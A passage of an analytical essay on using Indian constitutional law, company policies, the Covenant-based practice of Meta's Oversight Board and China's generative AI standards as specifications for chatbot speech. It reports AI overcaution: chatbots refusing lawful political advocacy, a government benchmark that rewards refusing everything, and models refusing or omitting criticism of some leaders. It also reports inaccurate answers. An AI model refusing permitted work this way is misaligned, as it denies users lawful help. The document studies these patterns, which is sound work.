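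Indian law gave the ministry few grounds to act. In *Apoorva Arora v. State* (2024), a case about a web series full of swearing, the Supreme Court held that vulgarity alone does not make language obscene. Section 66A, which might have covered the abuse, had been void since 2015. The view that one politician is more honest than another is ordinary political opinion, which a citizen may express much more rudely than Grok did.

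xAI's own terms did not forbid the language either. They warned users that the service might respond with coarse language and crude humour. OpenAI and Anthropic generally want their models to stay neutral on such questions, so ChatGPT or Claude would more likely have compared the two men's records than picked one. Indian law permits either approach.

The Wire reported that officials were also trying to decide whether the user who wrote the prompt, xAI, or X was responsible. Of the three, the user is the most responsible for a private draft, but Grok's replies on X appear in public at once. If a user tags Grok under a stranger's photograph and asks for an insult, nobody reviews the reply before the stranger can read it. Grok's developer therefore carries more responsibility than the maker of a private chatbot, even when the user wanted the abuse. The distinction between xAI and X mattered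 much less in practice after xAI bought X later that month.

In the same weeks, X was resisting what it considered misuse of the IT Act to create an additional process for blocking content (Waghre, 2025, *X in India*). The Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge that September, partly because a foreign company cannot rely on Article 19. A developer that wants to defend its chatbot's political answers in an Indian court would do better with an Indian user as a petitioner.

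The ministry took formal action over Grok in January 2026, on a different subject. Users had been getting Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, and the ministry ordered X to fix the problem and report back within 72 hours. Indian statutes clearly forbid much of that material, and the ministry could name the provisions it relied on. Most companies' policies also forbid much of it.

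### What the companies' rules require

Most developers mention local law mainly as a duty of the user. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all instruct users not to violate local law. These instructions do not specify when a model should refuse. OpenAI's Model Spec also requires the model itself to comply with local law.

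OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec set an objective point of view as the default on political questions, with a fair description of the main positions. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should, like a professional who deals with the public, give balanced information and usually keep its views on divisive issues to itself, but it should make the best case for a position when a user asks. Anthropic relaxed its usage policy in September 2025, replacing a broad ban on campaign material with narrower bans on deception and on targeting voters. Google has relied more on refusing whole categories of questions, as it did before the Indian election.

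The rules on hateful content are less precise. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, collected eight companies' terms in May and June 2025. Google barred users from "hateful" activities, with a loose exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Anthropic named specific conduct, such as promoting discrimination, but ended its list of protected characteristics with "any other identifying trait". Only Mistral, a French company, gave a closed list, which included caste. xAI had no rule on hate speech. None of the companies clearly explained which harm its rule was meant to prevent.

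Several of these rules would be hard to defend in an Indian court if Parliament enacted them. The Supreme Court struck down section 66A partly because the term "grossly offensive" was too vague, and DeepSeek's terms similarly banned "offensive" or "vulgar" content. Companies may write vague rules where legislatures may not, but vague rules from either make it equally hard for users to predict what a chatbot will write.

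Company policies generally protect religion as a characteristic of people, so they cover abuse of Muslims or Hindus but need not cover mockery of a prophet or a god. India's religious insult offence covers both if the speaker means to outrage believers. This is probably the deepest difference between Indian law and the companies' rules, and adding more protected groups would not remove it.

Few of the companies' rules adapt to a particular country in any detail. OpenAI allows little localisation beyond what the law requires. Anthropic leaves much of the adaptation to operators, who can adjust Claude's defaults for their own products. Google has a precedent in Google Maps, which shows all of Kashmir as part of India to users in India and shows the borders as disputed to most users elsewhere.

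The table gives examples of divergence. Indian law is stricter in the first three rows, and the company is stricter in the last three.

| Request | Indian law | Company rule or practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obscene verses about a goddess, to upset devout neighbours | Religious insult offence, up to three years in prison | xAI had no hate speech rule in mid-2025 |
| A post about a trader's old bankruptcy, true but of no public interest | Can be criminal defamation, even though it is true | Disinformation rules cover false or misleading claims |
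| A map of India showing Kashmir's borders as disputed | A 1961 statute punishes publishing maps that depart from the official one | Disinformation rules do not obviously cover it |
| Advice on turning Indian voters against the government | Political speech, outside the eight grounds | OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbade it as targeted manipulation |
| A question about a party during the 2024 election | Voters have a right to information | Google restricted Gemini's answers |
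| A Facebook post for one side of a lawful controversy | Protected advocacy | Claude Sonnet 4 refused 42% of such requests in a 2025 test |

The first three entries make the companies seem slightly more permissive than they are. Even if Grok wrote the verses, the user who asked for them would break Indian law and therefore xAI's terms. Other companies' harassment rules might cover the post about the trader.

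A developer operating in India must obey Indian law where it is stricter than company policy, but probably has no duty to answer where the law permits more than the policy does. Indian users can therefore end up with the stricter rule on every subject, such as the state's on religion and maps and the company's on political persuasion. They would benefit from Article 19(1)(a) only if the specification replaced the company's rules on political speech with the constitutional doctrine, for example by capping refusals.

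### How chatbots answer

Written rules do not fully predict how a chatbot behaves. The Future of Free Speech also sent 64 lawful but contentious requests to each of eight chatbots in August and September 2025. Of these, 24 were for the arguments behind a position and 40 were for a Facebook post promoting it. The topics included reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. A reply that did the task but also added counterarguments counted as an acceptance.

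| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% |

Most of the models were more willing to explain a view than to argue for it. Indian doctrine distinguishes between the two less sharply, because *Shreya Singhal* protects both discussion and advocacy. Under a cap on refusals, a model that will list the arguments for reparations should also write a post arguing for them.

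The results also changed quickly without any change in the law. In a smaller test in February 2024, Google's model had accepted 46% of requests and Anthropic's 36%. Users gained much more freedom in 18 months because companies decided to allow it, and companies could also decide to withdraw it.

This is only indirect evidence about India. The researchers wrote every request in English and sent each one once, and the topics they listed include Brazilian, French and American disputes but no Indian one. Companies have since replaced most of these models. Because every request was lawful, a model that complies with any request, lawful or not, would have scored 100%.

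The IT ministry's benchmark, *Inspect India Evals* (2026), has nearly the opposite fault. Its multilingual safety test consists entirely of harmful requests, in English and four Indian languages, including requests for content that incites communal violence. The correct response is always a refusal, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. All five models the ministry tested got perfect scores. They were modest-sized open-weight models, including the Indian Sarvam-M, not the chatbots in the two incidents.

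The ministry also ran only five samples of each test per model. A model that refused half of all harmful requests would still refuse all five about once in 32 attempts. On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% in English and 60% in Gujarati, which shows how noisy such small samples can be. The paper recommends at least 50 samples per task.

One part of the benchmark measures over-refusal. It mixes fraudulent requests about digital public services with ordinary ones, such as how to enrol in Aadhaar, the national identity system. Sarvam-M and Gemma 2 27B handled all five samples correctly, while DeepSeek-R1 14B handled one. The ministry could extend this design to speech by pairing a call for communal violence with harsh but lawful criticism of a minister. Currently, a developer that used the benchmark to show that its model is suitable for India would not learn whether the model wrongly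 refuses political criticism.

### Whose law applies

A developer that wants to follow local law must first decide which place counts as local. There are at least four candidates.

Applying the law of the user's location fits the ordinary idea that people obey the law of the place they are in, and a developer can usually estimate that location from an internet address. But travellers and people using virtual private networks can appear to be somewhere else, and a text written in one country can reach readers in another.

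If the law of the developer's home country applied, each model would follow one law for all its users, which is simple and predictable. But ChatGPT would answer Indian users under American law and DeepSeek would answer them under Chinese law, and those users would have no vote in either country.

If the server's location determined which law applied, the same question could fall under different laws at different times of day, because companies route requests to wherever they have spare capacity. A server's location may give a court power over a company, but it is a poor reason to change a model's answer.

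Someone harmed by a false accusation has a real interest in legal protection, wherever the accuser lives. The danger is that a head of state could claim the same protection against critics anywhere.

The Oversight Board's study suggests something like this may already be happening. In March 2026, its researchers sent requests to ten models from an internet address in Australia. The models refused 14% of requests for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in five countries with permissive laws on political criticism, and 34% of such requests about five countries that punish such criticism. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a flyer about the Thai king, although that law did not apply to a user in Australia.

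The Board could not establish the cause, and a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. The models' caution may come from their training data, without any instruction from a government or company. Taiwan, which has strong protection for speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, so local law cannot be the whole explanation. India was not among the ten.

Indian criminal law combines several of these approaches. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita applies to Indian citizens anywhere in the world, although a court needs the central government's permission to try an offence committed abroad. It also covers people abroad who abet an offence in India, which could matter to a foreign developer. The Information Technology Act applies to people of any nationality whose offence involves a computer in India.

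### A question about Kashmir, asked in Berlin

Suppose an Indian student in Berlin writes to a chatbot in Hindi. She asks why India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir. Then she asks for a post criticising India's August 2019 decision to end the region's special constitutional status. Finally, she asks for a post arguing that Kashmir should become independent.

A model should give the same full answer to the first request everywhere. The answer should include the United Nations' proposals for a referendum and the Indian government's position that the matter is settled. Nothing in Indian law prevents a model from describing a dispute.

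The second is also lawful in India. In *Javed Ahmad Hajam v. State of Maharashtra* (2024), the Supreme Court quashed a case against a professor who had called 5 August a "black day" for Jammu and Kashmir in his WhatsApp status. The Court held that every citizen has the right to criticise the 2019 decision. A model that refused because Kashmir is a sensitive subject would be stricter than Indian law.

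The third is much riskier. Parliament added the sovereignty and integrity of India to Article 19(2) with secession in mind. Section 152 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita punishes encouraging "feelings of separatist activities" with up to life imprisonment. The Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act covers support for a claim that part of India should secede, and it also applies to citizens abroad. It is unclear how far courts will protect a peaceful argument from these provisions.

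If the user's location determines which law applies, German law governs and the model should write the post. It should also warn the student that Indian law may apply to her if she is an Indian citizen, particularly if she plans to go home, so that she can make her own informed decision. If she were in Delhi, even a model with a cap on refusals might decline to write the call for independence, since valid statutes appear to cover it. The model should still explain separatists' arguments and tell her which law prevented it from writing the post.

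The Hindi adds little evidence that Indian law applies. It suggests who will read the post, but not where the student is or what her citizenship is, and many Hindi speakers are citizens of other countries. If the model applied Indian law because of the language, a Hindi speaker in Berlin would get a narrower answer than an English speaker there who asked the same thing.

If the student says the post is for a family group in Lucknow, the place of publication matters. Her relatives could get into trouble for forwarding it, so the warning should mention them. But a rule that applied Indian law whenever a text might reach India would cover nearly everything on the internet.

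### One rule or many

A single global rule limits what any one government can demand. Once a developer builds a separate Indian version, officials know the developer can change what Indians read without affecting anyone else, and other governments will ask for the same. A company with only one version can answer that any change would affect the whole world. A single version is also easier to test, and users in different countries can compare answers and notice changes.

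But someone has to write a global rule, and if a company does, Indians live under rules on politics and religion that they had no part in making. Mirza (2026), in *Meta must comply with Indian laws, not just global policies*, reported that unnamed government sources made a version of this complaint about social media in August 2026, when they insisted that Meta follow Indian law and not just its global policies. If the company instead tries to satisfy every country with one rule, the strictest laws apply everywhere. For example, an Australian would be unable to criticise the Thai king, and a German would have to use India's official map.

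Country-specific versions of a model can limit a restriction to the country that imposed it. Social media companies have long done this by geo-blocking, which hides a post in one country but not elsewhere. The Oversight Board regards this as a less restrictive way to comply with a law that conflicts with human rights standards. It also wants AI companies to tell users which restriction affected an answer and which country it came from.

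A global company would probably do better to train one model and add a small, separate set of rules for each country. These rules would include only restrictions that rest on a valid law, and the model would apply them only to users in that country and notify them when it did. The restrictions should stay out of training because a refusal learned there is hard to confine to one country. A ministry could still press for more rules, but each new rule would produce notices that users could see and challenge.

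## Meta's Oversight Board: human rights law as a private speech code

A company that wants one rule for every country could adopt international human rights law, which most governments have formally accepted, instead of writing its own. Meta has tried something like this for Facebook and Instagram. Since 2020, its Oversight Board, a panel of about 20 outside experts, has reviewed the company's decisions on individual posts, judging them partly by a human rights treaty. Meta has agreed to carry out the Board's rulings on those posts and to reply to its wider recommendations. The Board is the closest precedent for using Indian speech law as a specification, since it also applies law meant for states to a company's choices.

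### The Covenant's tests

The treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. By coincidence, its main speech clause is also Article 19. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, and a state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction passes three tests, which Benesch (2020), in *But Facebook's Not a Country*, explains for companies:

- **Legality.** The rule must be public, and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it.
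- **Legitimate aim.** The rule must protect national security, public order, public health, morals, or the rights and reputations of others.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must be the least intrusive way to achieve the aim, and in proportion to it.

An Indian lawyer would recognise most of this, and the third test closely resembles the proportionality test in Indian courts. The lists of aims differ more. The Covenant's list omits contempt of court and friendly relations with foreign states, but it includes the rights of others, which India's Supreme Court refused in *Kaushal Kishor* to accept as an extra ground for restricting speech. The Covenant's legality requirement is also looser in one respect. In India, even a government department's circular does not count as law, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, accepts that a norm can, so Benesch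 argues that a company's published rules can qualify.

When India joined the Covenant in 1979, it declared that it would apply these tests in conformity with Article 19 of its own Constitution. India therefore never agreed to change its speech law to match the Covenant.

Article 20(2) of the Covenant requires states to ban speech that promotes hatred based on nationality, race or religion if it amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence", whereas the Indian Constitution only permits restrictions on speech. The Covenant's wording has confused lawyers for decades, and in 2012 the UN's human rights office began a project to clarify it that produced the Rabat Plan of Action. The plan lists six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime: the context, the speaker, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the words, how far they spread, and how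 likely and imminent the harm is.

Under Article 20(2) of the Covenant, incitement to discrimination is enough, even without violence. The speech urging a town to stop buying from Muslim shopkeepers, which Indian law may well permit in calm conditions, asks listeners to discriminate by religion, and they could do so immediately. A model following a specification based on the Covenant would probably refuse to write it, whereas an Indian specification would need an extra rule to get the same result. The Covenant is weaker on caste, because Article 20(2) names only nationality, race and religion.

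### A sword in a Facebook post

In late October 2020 a user posted a meme in a public Facebook group for Indian Muslims. Attackers in France had recently killed people over cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad, and President Emmanuel Macron's response had led to protests in India. The meme showed a character from a Turkish television drama holding a sheathed sword. Its Hindi text said that if a *kafir* (non-believer) spoke against the Prophet, "the sword should be taken out of the sheath". The post included hashtags calling Macron the devil and urging a boycott of French products.

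Facebook left the post up after two users reported it. Then an outside organisation that advises Facebook on local conditions warned that the post could contribute to violence, and the company's local policy staff agreed. Facebook removed the post as a veiled threat and asked the Board to review the decision.

In *Protest in India against France*, published in February 2021, a majority of the Oversight Board overturned Facebook's removal of a post. On legality, the Board criticised Facebook for not telling users how it identifies veiled threats. Facebook's policy required moderators to have additional context but did not specify what kind. The Board accepted Facebook's aim of protecting the lives and safety of people the post might threaten, but its members disagreed about whether removal was necessary.

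The Board also discussed the Rabat factors and concluded that the post was not incitement under Article 20(2). It did not write up the factors one by one, but most of its findings fit under them:

| Rabat factor | What the decision found |
| --- | --- |
| Context | Protests in India over Macron's remarks were not reportedly violent |
| Speaker | No sign of an official, a public figure or anyone with special influence |
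| Intent | The majority read the post as criticism of Macron; the user sent no statement |
| Content and form | A television meme, a very broad target and a non-violent call for a boycott |
| Extent | About 30,000 views and fewer than 1,000 shares |
| Likelihood | No time or place for an attack, and no imminent harm |

The minority thought the killings in France made the threat realistic. They argued that Facebook should not wait for violence to be imminent before removing a post that intimidates people for speaking freely. They would also have deferred to the company's regional and language experts.

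Indian judges have disagreed in much the same way, over whether to apply the proximity test or the looser "tendency" standard in *Kedar Nath Singh*. The Covenant did not resolve the Board's disagreement, because both sides applied the same three tests. The majority also did not explain why a company, which cannot imprison anyone, should wait for as much danger as a state must before restricting speech.

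The majority had a stronger argument about the facts. Facebook had cited the Christchurch mosque massacre and an election in Bihar state as signs of tension. But the victims in Christchurch were Muslims, and the Board's researchers found that religious violence had not been a feature of the election. To establish such facts, the Board commissioned a research institute with access to more than 3,200 country experts and a separate firm of linguists, whereas a chatbot has only a few seconds and perhaps a search engine.

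The decision cites no Indian statute or judgment, although the post was partly in Hindi and addressed Indian Muslims. An Indian court would probably have started with the group enmity offence and asked what the user intended.

Context can also justify removing milder words. The Oversight Board has since listed a post accusing a Pakistani election candidate of blasphemy among the kinds of content companies should remove. Such an accusation can be dangerous in Pakistan even without a threat of violence, because mobs there have killed people over similar claims.

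### Kaye, Aswad, Benesch and Douek

The idea of holding platforms to the Covenant owes most to David Kaye, a law professor who was then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression. Di Stefano (2024), in *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, calls his 2018 report a turning point. Kaye urged companies to write human rights standards directly into their terms of service and to meet the same tests as states. Douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, sets out Kaye's case before criticising it. One of his best arguments is that human rights law gives a company a better answer to an authoritarian government, because a ministry can dismiss a company's own rules more easily than rights the state has promised to uphold. Facebook invoked human rights law in 2020, when it said it would challenge a Thai order to block a group of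 a million members that criticised the king. It still blocked the group in Thailand in the meantime.

Evelyn Aswad, another law professor, reads the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to mean that companies should align their speech rules with the Covenant. The principles are not binding, though the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Aswad applied the tests to Twitter's rules and found the rules vague. She interprets necessity strictly. As Benesch reports it, a company that bans users has to find out whether the bans achieve anything and whether harmful speech simply grows on smaller platforms. Aswad also doubted that companies would put the public interest ahead of profit.

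Benesch, who founded a research group on speech that leads to violence, agrees with both of them but thinks the law needs interpretation before a company can use it. She argues that a company has no national security to protect, so it should not restrict speech on that ground unless a state legitimately orders it to. It should restrict speech on public order grounds only to prevent severe disruption, such as mass violence. Protecting the rights and reputations of others could justify almost any rule, including a ban on insults, unless someone defines that ground more narrowly. She also finds two of the Rabat factors awkward to apply online. Once mass violence is imminent, it is usually too late to prevent it by removing posts. Intent can also change as a post spreads, because the person who wrote it may want violence while those who share it do not.

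Douek mainly objects that human rights law leaves companies too much choice. She thinks that in hard cases a platform's lawyer would often adopt the same policy without it. Its sources even conflict. The European Union's top court has allowed orders that make platforms filter out certain posts, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids censorship in advance. A company can therefore do roughly what it likes, describe the result as respect for human rights, and gain what she calls "undeserved legitimacy dividends". She values the discipline of giving reasons, but points out that many constitutions already require the same proportionality analysis.

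The sword case supports her point about vagueness, since the tests could justify either outcome. It is weaker evidence that the law makes no difference, because Facebook had to defend its reading of Indian politics to outsiders and lost.

In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) later credited the Board with real independence and with reforms that campaigners had sought for years. But she called its use of human rights law shallow and found that it often avoided the hardest questions. She also objected that the Board tracks whether Meta implements its recommendations, but not whether users are better off. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) covers 326 recommendations to which the company had responded by the end of 2025. That number alone gives little indication of what users gained.

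### From removing posts to writing them

Benesch's point that Facebook is not a country also applies to chatbots, and to any specification built from limits on the state. A model cannot assess threats to national security. Vagueness is a bigger problem for a model than for the Board, because different models interpret the same principle differently and nobody publishes those differences.

A developer could also gain the legitimacy Douek describes by announcing that its model follows human rights law, without changing any of the model's refusals. Outsiders can test for this. In March 2026, the Oversight Board asked Claude Sonnet 4 for protest flyers against political leaders. The model wrote all five requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king. Some refusals cited a general rule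 against flyers about political leaders. A rule applied to only some leaders fails the legality test because users can't tell from it what the model will write.

Douek's objection about scale has less force for language models. Under human rights law, an independent person should consider each restriction individually, which platforms cannot do for billions of posts. A model already processes each request in full, so individual assessment adds little work. But this does not provide an independent person, and most chatbots offer no appeal to a human. In another Indian case, over a post about the Hindu nationalist RSS, the Oversight Board criticised Facebook for not reviewing the user's appeal and warned against mistakes that silence religious minorities.

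Another of her objections is that platforms need to remove spam, nudity and other lawful material, because a site that carried all of it would be unusable. This mostly doesn't apply to a private chat with a language model, where nobody else has to see the crude poem that a user requests. It does apply if the model acts as an agent and posts the poem for strangers to read.

Imminence works even less well as a test for a model than for a platform. Almost no harm is imminent while a text is still a draft, so a model that refused only when harm was imminent would write nearly anything. It should instead assess what harm would probably follow soon after publication, in the conditions the user describes. Intent is somewhat easier to assess, because the model can question the user, though not the people who will forward the text.

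Necessity is probably the most useful of the three tests for a model, because a model has many options short of refusing. Suppose the user in the sword case had asked a chatbot to write the meme. The chatbot could have written the attack on Macron and the call to boycott French goods, then asked what the sword was supposed to mean. Refusing the whole request would have failed the test, because a milder response was available.

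### Wider reach, thinner roots

Benesch counted 173 countries that had ratified the Covenant by 2020. A global company that used it could apply the same standard to Hindi speakers in Berlin and Delhi, and no single government could rewrite that standard. This independence from governments has a large exception, however. Helfer and Land (2023), in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, note that Meta's decisions to comply with local law are outside the Board's remit. If India lawfully orders Meta to block a post, the Board cannot reverse Meta's decision to obey.

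The Board was also deciding only twelve to sixteen cases a year when they wrote, far too few to match what Indian courts have covered since 1950. Kaye would reply that companies can also draw on regional human rights courts and national courts in democracies. But those courts do not bind one another, and an engineer would have no equivalent of Article 141 or bench size to rank their rulings.

The Covenant also has a weaker democratic basis. India's executive could join it without a vote in Parliament, and Indian voters cannot amend it. They can elect a Parliament that can amend Article 19 of the Constitution, for better or worse, as Parliament did in 1963. Voters have even less influence over the Board, which a company created and funds.

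That money is now uncertain. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, Meta committed $130 million at the launch, $150 million in 2022, and at least $30 million a year for three years from 2024. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced funding through 2028. Meta did not disclose the amount (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). Platformer reported in *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* that the company had already cut its support significantly in 2026 and had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Helfer and Land consider this kind of dependence daunting but familiar, because international human rights courts also rely on the states they judge.

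The Board is still active. In September 2026 it ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes and made nine recommendations, according to Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026). One was a fabricated video of a Scottish councillor, which Meta had left up. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees. In October the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on how Meta handles elections, including Brazil's. Carozza's *What We're Working on Next* (2026) sets out the Board's plans for the year, which include more work on AI.

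Indian doctrine is a better starting point for a national model than the Covenant, because it has more decided cases and Indians have some control over it. The Covenant can still fill a gap such as the boycott speech, provided the developer says that it is going beyond Indian law. The Board's practice of publishing its reasons, including the minority's, would also be worth copying for disputed refusals. Whoever reviews those refusals should have several years' funding held in a trust, so that the developer cannot take the money back. Meta pays the Board through an irrevocable trust, which protects the money already paid in but does not oblige Meta to pay more.

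## China: national speech rules already imposed on models

Unlike Meta, which chose to let outsiders judge its decisions by human rights law, chatbot developers in China are required to follow national speech rules. A technical standard turns those rules into tests with pass marks. This is the clearest working example of a state's speech rules serving as a specification for model behaviour.

### From Article 4 to a question bank

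The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research that stays inside an institution. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity and social stability, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, is obscene, or is false and harmful. Providers must also prevent discrimination and respect other people's reputation and privacy.

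Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of whatever its model writes. In India, the dispute over Gemini left the provider's responsibility unresolved, since nobody established whether Google was an intermediary. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. Regulators can suspend a service in serious cases. Providers must handle users' complaints promptly and tell them the outcome, but no article requires a model to answer a lawful question.

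Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 services had completed this filing by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months. Another 955 applications, which use models that others have already filed, had completed a simpler local registration. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes tighter enforcement this year, driven by labelling rules for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

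A phrase such as "harming the nation's image" is hard for an engineer to test a model against. In February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, made such phrases testable in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It also told providers to submit an assessment report when they file. The version now in force, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025.

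Both versions contain the same list of 31 risks. Eight concern political and other banned content and closely follow Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial violations, seven the rights of other people, and two the accuracy and usefulness of services in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider builds banks of questions around these risks and draws samples from them:

| What the test measures | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
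| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

One of the 31 risks is inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability. For this risk, a provider needs at least 200 keywords, 50 questions for testing content and 20 questions the model must refuse. The full keyword library has at least 10,000 entries. The provider should update it weekly and the question banks monthly.

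The third test is unusual. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A Chinese chatbot therefore cannot pass by declining to discuss politics, as Gemini largely did before India's 2024 election.

But the model's answers also have to pass the content test. If a user asks how China chooses its leaders, a refusal counts against the model on the third test, and a critical answer might count against it on the first, as harm to the national image. A summary of the official procedure is safe on both. Together, the two tests reward a model for answering but leaving out the awkward parts.

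The 2025 standard is looser than its predecessor in some respects. Under the 2024 document, providers were to suspend users, or take similar measures, after three consecutive illegal or "unhealthy" inputs or five in a day. Providers now set their own threshold. The 2025 standard also drops the explicit requirement to build only on foundation models that have been filed. It labels the risk list and the test methods "for reference", although the 90% mark remains in the main text and depends on that list. The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654, means that it is recommended, not mandatory. Editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who published an English translation in May 2026, think it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive industry. A company that wants to complete its filing still has a strong reason to comply,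 because the standard's stated purposes include supporting filing and registration.

### Refusal and omission across countries

Models from outside China also avoid political subjects. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures. They asked in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported, and collected 156,486 responses. About 3.3% were refusals, which the researchers call hard censorship. These include error messages and stock replies as well as refusals the model composes itself.

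They call omission "soft censorship". They used another model to check whether each description mentioned, for example, a person's crimes or contributions to human rights. They counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned. They use the word "censorship" loosely and do not claim that every gap was deliberate.

Models tended to refuse more often when a question was in the language of their provider's home country or about its people. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about anyone else. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many models, however, were not clearly more likely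 to refuse questions about people from their provider's country.

Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but omitted a great deal. The Chinese pass marks would encourage this behaviour, although the study cannot show that they caused it. Claude also had a high rate of omissions, which no Chinese standard explains. Both models wrote relatively short answers, and short answers leave more out, whatever the reason for their length. The omission measure is also weaker than the refusal measure because it relies on what 80% of models say, and most of the models were Western, so it largely reflects what Western models say. In the English test on crimes, the models reached that level of agreement about only nine of the 57 figures born in China.

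### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

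Two comparisons suggest that weaker technology or different training text cannot explain the whole gap. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models behaved much more like the others. Changing the language from Chinese to English also made less difference than changing the developer's country. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was released before the 2023 measures took effect, but it also came from a university, so its timing is weak evidence that the measures increased refusals. Pan and Xu do not claim that regulation caused the difference.

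They also found failures that a count of refusals would miss. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Models can also refuse harmless requests. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

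The best evidence about what the models refuse comes from an experiment with newer ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 lawful, non-violent political requests on 18 topics. Some asked for help expressing an opinion and others for help organising people. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government.

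The four Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The American ones included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In English, they refused these shares of the requests:

| Requests | Chinese models | American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
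| Expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi gave detailed help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

Whether the Chinese models refused a request depended more on whether it involved organising people than on whether it opposed the government. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 41.7% of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often left criticism up but removed posts that could bring people together. The models are less selective than those censors, since they refused so much plain criticism, even though they could generally distinguish it from mobilisation. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead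 of carrying them out, three of the four did so without refusing, and they classified 95% of the plain criticism as involving no mobilisation.

The models avoided the task without openly refusing in 23% of answers in Chinese and 2% in English, for example by sending the user to an official channel. The gap in open refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad was about 20 percentage points in Chinese, compared with about 62 in English.

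Like Pan and Xu, Liu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of regulation. When they compared harmful political requests with equally harmful non-political ones, the difference between Chinese and American developers was not statistically significant. American models were also more cautious about China, and no Chinese filing rule explains this caution in models like Claude. Training text may explain some of it. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

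### The same cap under a different constitution

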